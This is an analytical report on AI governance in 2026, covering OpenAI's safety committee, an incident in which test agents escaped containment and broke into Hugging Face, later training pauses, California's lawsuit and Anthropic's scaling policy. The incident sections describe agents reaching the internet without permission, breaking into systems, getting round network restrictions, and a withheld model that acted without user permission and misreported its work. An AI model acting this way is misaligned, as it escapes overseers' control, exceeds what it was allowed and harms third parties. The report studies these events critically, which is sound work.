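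The agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General keeps the SSC as a committee of the nonprofit. It also requires the company's directors, and SSC members when they act for the committee, to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. If delaying a model for three months would cost a billion dollars, they could not take that cost into account.

This rule is stronger than anything in ordinary PBC law, but it doesn't require caution, since a director could honestly think that launching sooner serves the mission. The rule also covers only safety and security. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule doesn't explicitly extend to lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

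The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when the risk thresholds would allow the release. Leadership therefore can't defend a launch just by showing that the SAG recommended it and the model passed every test, because the committee could decide that the tests were bad and halt the launch.

California also obtained a promise that the company and the nonprofit would sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the company would have to ask for approval before a launch.

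Several terms are meant to keep the committee informed and equipped. The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer, and he receives whatever its directors receive, including extra material on safety. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff, services and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

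Within a year of the restructuring, a second nonprofit director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training from outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer on their duties to each board. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The nonprofit must notify California before any material change to the SSC's authority, and it promised the Delaware Department of Justice advance notice of significant changes in governance. These requirements make it harder for OpenAI to drop the terms quietly. Neither OpenAI nor California can end their agreement alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Enforcement still depends on the two attorneys general, but this arrangement is better than a voluntary committee because officials outside the company now have a written promise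 and the power to enforce it.

According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed authority that his committee already had. That is probably true of the power to halt a release, but OpenAI can no longer remove that power at will.

### What the committee has done

For about its first year as an independent body, the SSC had no public record of stopping anything. In a November 2025 interview with O'Brien, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Critics objected to this silence. Weissman, who opposed the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

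On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information or data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony from the trial transcript and counts it as compliance with the agreements.

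This is the best evidence that any part of OpenAI's oversight works. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* advised readers to assume that OpenAI does whatever its leaders want, and predicted that the SAG, the SSC and the board would not successfully object. The SSC did so at least twice. Kolter was under oath, and OpenAI's own staff could easily have exposed a false statement.

But Kolter's testimony about the two delays doesn't establish which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what danger. A week's delay to a minor model, which the chief executive didn't mind, would show little about the committee's strength. Without these details, the lack of pushback could mean either that the company respects the committee or that the committee has only asked for things the company was happy to give. A long delay to an important model while a rival was launching would be a clearer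 test, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that has happened.

The informal delays may be more revealing, because they suggest that the SSC reviews models before release and that the company waits for its questions. A part-time committee can easily slow a launch by asking for another set of test results, because it doesn't have to accuse anyone of recklessness or prove that the model is dangerous.

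There is no record so far of what the SSC has done about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but the company hasn't said whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain its models.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, but will take no part in its model evaluations or in any of its work related to OpenAI.

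Christiano is an unusual choice for OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these numbers express his own beliefs and don't come from a precise model. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He also said that he was not joining to endorse or criticise OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

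Christiano's appointment makes the SSC more credible, mostly because journalists and the attorneys general would want to know why if he resigned in protest. His risk estimates are already public, and his reputation doesn't depend on OpenAI. He can also see what is missing from a Safeguards Report, which is harder for a lawyer or a retired general. But he is only one member. He also joined after the committee's two known delays, so there is no record of how he uses the position.

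The appointment probably also fills the second nonprofit-only seat. Christiano is a full director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Delaware asked for two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board, and Christiano fits that description. California's wording differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Under a strict reading, "current" might mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. It would be surprising if California took that view, since a new director with no ties to the company's board serves the purpose better than an existing one who gave up a seat there. The Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to both attorneys general but didn't say that it satisfied this requirement.

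### Overlapping boards

Before Christiano arrived, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain argues that this could make the nonprofit's control meaningless. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but its board members would mostly be appointing and removing themselves. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

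Overlap between the boards is a real but smaller problem for the SSC, because on safety matters directors legally owe the same loyalty whichever board they are sitting on. Overlap also helps, since a director who attends the company's meetings is more likely to hear about a launch in time. A fully separate board could easily be as poorly informed as the one that fired Altman.

The Foundation's financial interest in OpenAI is harder to separate from safety decisions. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed and might bias the SSC. The committee's members must ignore shareholders'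 interests when making safety decisions, but they will know that a higher share price means more money for the Foundation.

Other shareholders can also remove members of the company's board by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They can't remove Kolter or Christiano this way, because neither is on that board. The two men's positions depend on their fellow directors at the nonprofit, most of whom also sit on the company's board.

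### Part-time members without known staff

The SSC's members are part-time. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later Not For Private Gain, whose reports Calvin helps to write, found no public sign that OpenAI's nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive.

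Testimony at the trial by Taylor, who chairs both boards, partly supported the critics. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This accurately describes who employs the researchers, but it leaves out the power of the nonprofit's committee to overrule the company on safety.

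Even two or three technical staff who reported only to Kolter could read the raw test logs and tell the SSC which questions to ask. The company would have to supply them for free, so cost is no obstacle. OpenAI's best counterargument is that the SSC doesn't need its own staff. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would benefit from regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, and the agreement with California entitles the nonprofit to the company's people and models. Those teams know far more about the models than a few new hires would, but they also work for the chief executive, and the SSC most needs help when it suspects that the chief executive's account is incomplete.

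### Unpublished terms and OpenAI's answers

OpenAI has not published the documents that define the SSC's powers: the 2024 resolution, the contract that creates the approval right, and the agreement on staff and resources. It must give California the approval contract and any material changes to it, so the state can check those terms. OpenAI also hasn't explained what counts as a safety and security decision. It is therefore unclear whether the SSC must approve every major release or only reviews the ones that leadership brings to it, and whether its approval right covers risky training runs inside the company or begins only when a model is ready to launch. Not For Private Gain also calls on OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a public share offering, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

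OpenAI could answer in its yearly report, but it had not published one by early September 2026, about seven weeks before the first anniversary of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to disclose when and how the SSC had delayed models, what resources the committee has, and how it learned of the incidents that led up to the Hugging Face attack. The agreement requires only that the report be fully public and demonstrate progress toward the mission, so a promotional account of grants and new products might satisfy it.

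OpenAI has otherwise said little in reply to its critics. Route Fifty reported that the company did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked in 2025 about safeguards for the Foundation's independence. In September 2026 it did not respond when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the recent incidents, and Kolter had not commented on them publicly, according to Сизов. The OpenAI Foundation came closest to an answer when it appointed Christiano, saying that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

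Kolter's appeal to confidentiality has some merit. Directors speak more freely in private, and a detailed account of why the SSC delayed a model could show attackers where its safeguards are weak. These are reasons to withhold the details, but they don't justify withholding the number of delays, their dates or their length. Kolter gave the number in open court six months after declining to discuss the subject, with no obvious harm to the committee or the company.

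## OpenAI's safety decisions after the 2026 Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest public test so far of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In July 2026, nine months after OpenAI's restructuring, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain, and agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

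OpenAI's staff had been making decisions about these agents since May. After the attack, the company paused training twice and withheld a model it had planned to release. It has published dates and reasons for most of these decisions, but it has rarely said who made them.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Training continues after a team sees agents reach the internet | Not public |
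| 27 June | A hacking evaluation continues after a security alert | On-call staff |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after a server failure | Not public |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack | Not public; the SSC oversees the review that follows |
| Announced 18 August | Two-week training pause; largest planned run on hold | Not public |
| 28 August | The large run restarts | Not public |
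| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical and its safeguards as sufficient | Not public |
| 20 September and after | One training run stops, then all work of that kind | Staff stopped the run; who ordered the wider pause is not public |
| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public; the head of safety systems explained it |

### Warnings before the attack

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI disclosed this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but didn't name the team or say who, if anyone, the team told.

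On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If they had stopped it, OpenAI would probably have lost a few days of test results.

A week later, the agents' activity overloaded an internal server and took it down. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, closed a weakness it knew about and rebuilt the server. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board, so they had little reason to suspect anything worse than a security problem with one server. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, according to Not For Private Gain, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart.

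There is no public sign that the SAG had reviewed the model most responsible for the attack, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Someone may have decided that the Preparedness Framework applied to it, but a company could easily read the framework as excluding a prototype built only for study. The SSC's oversight may not have covered such prototypes either, since the examples Kolter gave in court were delays to models awaiting release.

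OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It later found that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The choice of which work to monitor probably mattered as much as the choice made on 27 June.

OpenAI accepts part of the blame. In its technical report it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day it used "should" instead of "could".

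### Disclosure in July

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, but did not know by whom. OpenAI began investigating an alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident promptly once it understood what had happened, but this was more than a week after the break-in.

OpenAI (2026) said in that announcement that it was regularly briefing the SSC, which was overseeing its review, on new infrastructure controls and their impact. A week later it said it would take the completed review to both the SSC and the SAG. The SSC was therefore involved by late July. OpenAI hasn't published what either body concluded.

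The research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period is sensible for studying what the agents did, but it leaves out the team's discovery in May, the on-call staff's decision in June and the response to the outage. OpenAI was therefore the only investigator of its most important mistakes.

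### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let each kind of work resume only after checking it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

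OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause.

OpenAI used "we" throughout its account of the pause, which leaves it unclear who made the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke at a briefing for reporters, but that doesn't mean he made it. If the SSC demanded the pause, that would be the committee's most forceful known action. If Sam Altman ordered it and told the committee afterwards, the pause provides evidence about Altman but very little evidence about the committee.

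### Astra and the missing Critical standard

Astra, the model that OpenAI suspected had reached the Critical threshold, was not involved in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on 7 August the company paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown.

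The framework arguably required more than a slowdown, because OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. But on 7 August it said only that Astra *might* be Critical. It formally designated Astra as Critical 25 days later, in the same post that announced Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. As a result, OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, and never clearly triggered its promise to halt.

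OpenAI can say in its defence that it treated Astra as dangerous from the day it first had doubts, which is better than waiting for certainty. Still, whoever decides when a model is designated can also decide when the strictest duties begin. A future framework could fix this by applying those duties as soon as the company can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before the designation, even though the run was meant to produce future versions of Astra. The company said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place.

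Evidence supported the decision to release Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the July incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

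The British government's AI Security Institute, however, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two sets of tests measured different things, so both results can be right. Someone had to decide how much weight to give each result, and OpenAI had given that job to the SAG. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but didn't mention the SAG or the SSC.

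### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

The SAG depends on staff to test models and write up the results. OpenAI's Preparedness team did much of this work, but the Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded it at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added that different people were now responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that no single team had an overview of all the risks.

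The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and explained that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added the denial to its story and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

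Much of this dispute is about what counts as a team. Both sides agree that OpenAI divides the work by subject among senior staff. The reporting line to Jain partly addresses the criticism, since at least one person should see all the risks together. But Jain has other duties, and a dedicated team is more likely to notice a danger that falls between two subjects, such as a research model that is learning to hack its own training environment. OpenAI also reorganised at a bad time. The previous head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack, so the people assessing the risks were changing just as OpenAI was deciding when to resume its work.

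### The September pause

By September OpenAI was disclosing problems more readily. On 16 September it described six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October, and promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days of a decision that they were ready, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*.

OpenAI had also written new emergency rules. After the most severe alerts, it now expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It also promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it.

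These rules were soon tested when, on 20 September, an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported. If the alert was in the most severe category, which is unclear, staff took about five times as long as the new rule allowed.

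OpenAI's next decision was much more cautious than its decision in early July. It paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the fix worked and attacked its own systems to look for other gaps. It also permanently abandoned the model in question. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In July, the company had repaired the server and restarted hacking tests within three days of the outage.

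OpenAI didn't identify who ordered this pause either, but it did explain which assumption had failed. Its safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Knowing such assumptions helps an overseer, because a committee of part-time directors can't inspect a network but can ask what happens if an assumption is wrong.

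### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model it had released that month. It had been aiming for an October launch, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The new version was better at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less reliable at describing what it had done.

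In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns behind the delay. So warnings from staff reached someone with the power to act on them, which had not happened in June. Whether that person was Jain, Altman or a member of the SSC isn't public.

This is the best single piece of evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety. The reported reasons concerned the model's behavior, not a new capability threshold, so a company that wanted to do the minimum could probably have launched it. But the lost revenue is easy to overstate, because OpenAI was already selling the previous Astra and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The announcement also came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump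 about the misuse of their models. A model that customers loved and only safety staff objected to would be a harder test of this willingness.

### Staged reviews that the SAG "may" see

In its November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, use by employees, and external release. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. This is a clear improvement, because the July attack began in the research stage, long before anyone would have held a launch review.

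OpenAI was less definite about who carries out these reviews, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by" the SSC. This wording doesn't require OpenAI to consult either body. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that the SAG "oversees the Preparedness Framework". Leadership made the final decision under that framework, but the SAG had a definite place in the process.

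One innocent explanation is that OpenAI may have meant that the SAG takes the difficult cases. The new process covers many more decisions than the old one, and a small group of senior staff can't examine every training run. If that is what OpenAI meant, it should say what makes a case difficult and who decides, since the on-call staff in June evidently didn't think theirs was. The older wording still stands until OpenAI replaces the framework.

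Stopping a model is becoming easier. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the same post describes a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But most of the delay in September came from people who weren't sure whether to give the order.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

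California is suing both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Foundation's board contains the SSC, so the suit targets OpenAI's overseer as well. The two claims rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta could have tried to enforce the 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring, but he would have had to prove that directors put something ahead of the mission or that the SSC lacked the powers promised to it, which may be harder than proving that OpenAI misled the public.

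According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, and not all of them were cyberattacks. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the Foundation and the company would together owe about $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. Bonta's other requests matter far more. He wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make it hand over any profits from the practices at issue.

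OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI laboratory has identified. He cited the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Later that week, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors.

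Pusateri is right that OpenAI isn't alone, since Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models broke into real systems during tests. This is a reason for California to look at those companies too, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept testing after 27 June. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

### Failed oversight or late oversight

The record from May to July supports the harsher view of OpenAI's oversight. Staff noticed the problem about six weeks before the attack, and an alert gave them a second chance to stop it. As far as outsiders know, neither warning reached the SAG or the SSC. If so, the directors can't be blamed for ignoring the warnings, but the SSC's job includes overseeing OpenAI's safety processes, and the rule for when staff must report an escaping model is one of the most central.

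OpenAI's record since late July is better. It delayed its largest training run, stopped its most capable models in September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that cared only about speed would have done less. Not For Private Gain, a persistent critic, gives OpenAI some credit for following its framework by pausing work on Astra. OpenAI also learned from its mistakes, since in September it tested its repairs before resuming.

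But OpenAI made these decisions while several state attorneys general were demanding documents and journalists were following every incident, so its managers had good reasons to be careful even without the SAG and SSC. The pauses are therefore strong evidence that the company can slow down, but only weak evidence that its overseers can make it slow down. Strong evidence of that would require at least one case in which leaders wanted to continue and one of the two bodies stopped them. Kolter's testimony about two formal delays comes closest, but he gave it two months before the attack.

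OpenAI could settle most of this by disclosing when someone first told the SSC that agents were escaping, when the committee learned of the decision to resume tests on 7 July, and whether it approved each pause before or after it began. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. If the case goes ahead, the state can try to get the answers through the court.

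## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the people who apply it

OpenAI has rarely disclosed who made its safety decisions in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is clearer about this in its written policy. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable. But the current policy is much looser than Anthropic's first one. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it now relies mainly on publishing its reasoning and inviting outsiders to criticise it.

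### What Anthropic will do alone

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July covers four dangers. The first two are that a model might help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, or help a well-funded team invent new ones. The third is that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might sabotage important work. The fourth is that a model might automate research, particularly AI research, and so bring on the other dangers very quickly.

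For each danger, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Under the industry-wide standards, developers should give a strong argument that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will campaign for these standards but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The protections Anthropic promises can differ greatly from those it thinks developers need. If a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need security at about level 4 on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That level means withstanding most attacks by the best state hackers. Anthropic promises that its own protections would be at least as strong as its existing ones, which it calls ASL-3, and would apply to more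 kinds of request. It would also advise governments on how to detect such weapons.

Anthropic's own plans are more demanding for automated research. It promises to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. It also plans to run ambitious security research projects and improve its internal testing until its staff find more ways round its filters than outside bounty hunters do.

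Anthropic sets goals for this work in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It reported that by April 2026 it had met two of them by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, but Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

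### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, it must describe the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, its safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. It must also discuss whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and explain why the benefits justify the risks.

The reports also cover unreleased models if Anthropic decides that their risks significantly exceed those it has already reported. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of it within 30 days of deciding that it is riskier. Covering unreleased models is valuable because OpenAI's 2026 attack came mostly from a prototype that the company never meant to release.

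After publishing a report, Anthropic must keep to the safeguards described there or disclose noteworthy changes, normally in the next report. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

The public gets a redacted version. Anthropic may remove trade secrets, private information and anything that could help an attacker, but it has to disclose each redaction and try to give a reason.

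### Who drafts, challenges and approves

Anthropic's experts write the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The company did a trial run of this process in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) named four authors and two internal reviewers, and Anthropic published the internal review alongside one by METR. Publishing the names and the internal review was good practice, but the current policy doesn't require either.

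The draft and the internal feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or launch models. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

They don't have to send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which can replace most of the directors, until they have approved it. The internal feedback goes with it, so directors can read the objections of the company's experts. The directors could still intervene, but only by reversing a decision the chief executive has already made.

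Both the board and the LTBT must approve the report if a major role in the decision to proceed is played by the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. A company in a race can always make this argument. The requirement is the strongest check in the policy because it applies to the excuse that Anthropic is most likely to need. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, and managers could avoid the extra vote by writing a report that hardly mentions rivals.

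| Decision | Chief executive and officer | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an ordinary risk report and the plans that depend on it | Decide | Learns afterwards | Learns afterwards |
| Approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | Approve first | Must approve | Must approve |
| Choose an outside reviewer | Not specified | Gives advice | Must approve |
| Amend the RSP | Propose | Must approve | Gives advice |

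Anthropic gives more people a say in ordinary release decisions than OpenAI does, but it has no body with an explicit right to halt a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. Anthropic's board could stop a launch through the general control that any board has over its company.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, approves decisions to develop or launch models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure there are enough resources to carry it out, and interprets it when its meaning is unclear. The officer also proposes amendments and receives some of the staff's reports of noncompliance.

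The current text makes clear that the officer both makes decisions and challenges them, which Stelling and colleagues had found unclear in 2025. An officer who approved a launch on a generous reading of the policy would also be in charge of correcting that reading. The policy's one provision for this conflict is that at least one recipient of a complaint about the officer must be a board member.

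Two of Anthropic's founders have served as Responsible Scaling Officer. AI Productivity, a trade website, reported that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish in 2024. Founders are harder for a chief executive to push aside than ordinary employees, and both men know the technology well. But they helped build the company and presumably own a lot of it, so it is hard to call them independent.

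Other staff can also check the risk report. At least 200 employees must receive the complete version, and staff with regular security clearance get one with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with that clearance were entitled to the complete version. Anthropic explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is reasonable, but fewer people can now compare all the evidence with the conclusion.

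### The pause that Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each specifying the safeguards that a progressively more dangerous class of model would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, the company committed, regardless of what others did, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

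Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed some flexibility even before 2026. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic would not automatically have had to stop all work if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. It could "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" while it finished them. But it had to reduce the risk to those levels whatever its rivals were doing.

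The February 2026 rewrite removed that duty. Anthropic now promises to delay its work in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. First, if it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It can end this delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay until it can match them.

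Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, which is probably when a pause would be hardest and when the public would most want to know what the company will do. The evidence requirements are also hard to meet, because AI companies keep their unreleased models secret and Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence of how far behind other companies are.

Anthropic has always been free to pause at any time, as it clarified in April 2026. It now states in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

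### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would fall behind and lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation hadn't arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

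Anthropic also thought the old policy was too rigid. Nobody can specify years ahead exactly which tests will reveal a dangerous model or which safeguards will contain it, and a fixed list could force a company to spend effort on the wrong things. The new policy instead calls for a convincing argument and does not prescribe the method.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who co-wrote the pilot report, publicly defended the rewrite. He had previously written a well-known report in favour of "if-then commitments", under which a company promises specific safeguards if its models reach specific abilities. Critics accused him of changing his position, but his doubts about stopping alone predate the rewrite. In a 2023 essay, *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that the whole world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was less certain a partial pause would be good.

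The argument is strongest for a company that is behind, since its pause would change little, and weaker for the leader. If the leading company stopped and published its reasons, governments and rivals would have to take the danger more seriously, and competitors would lose a model to copy and try to match. Every leading company can also use the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop, however great the danger. Anthropic answers that only regulation or a joint agreement can solve this problem, and it has lobbied for governments to have the power to block releases. That may be right, but the problem remains until such rules exist.

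### Whether a promise that can change is worth anything

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle. Some people outside the company recall employees telling them that the RSP was the explicit commitment they should hold Anthropic to. If Anthropic could withdraw that commitment before it had ever led the company to pause, readers have little reason to trust the promises that replaced it.

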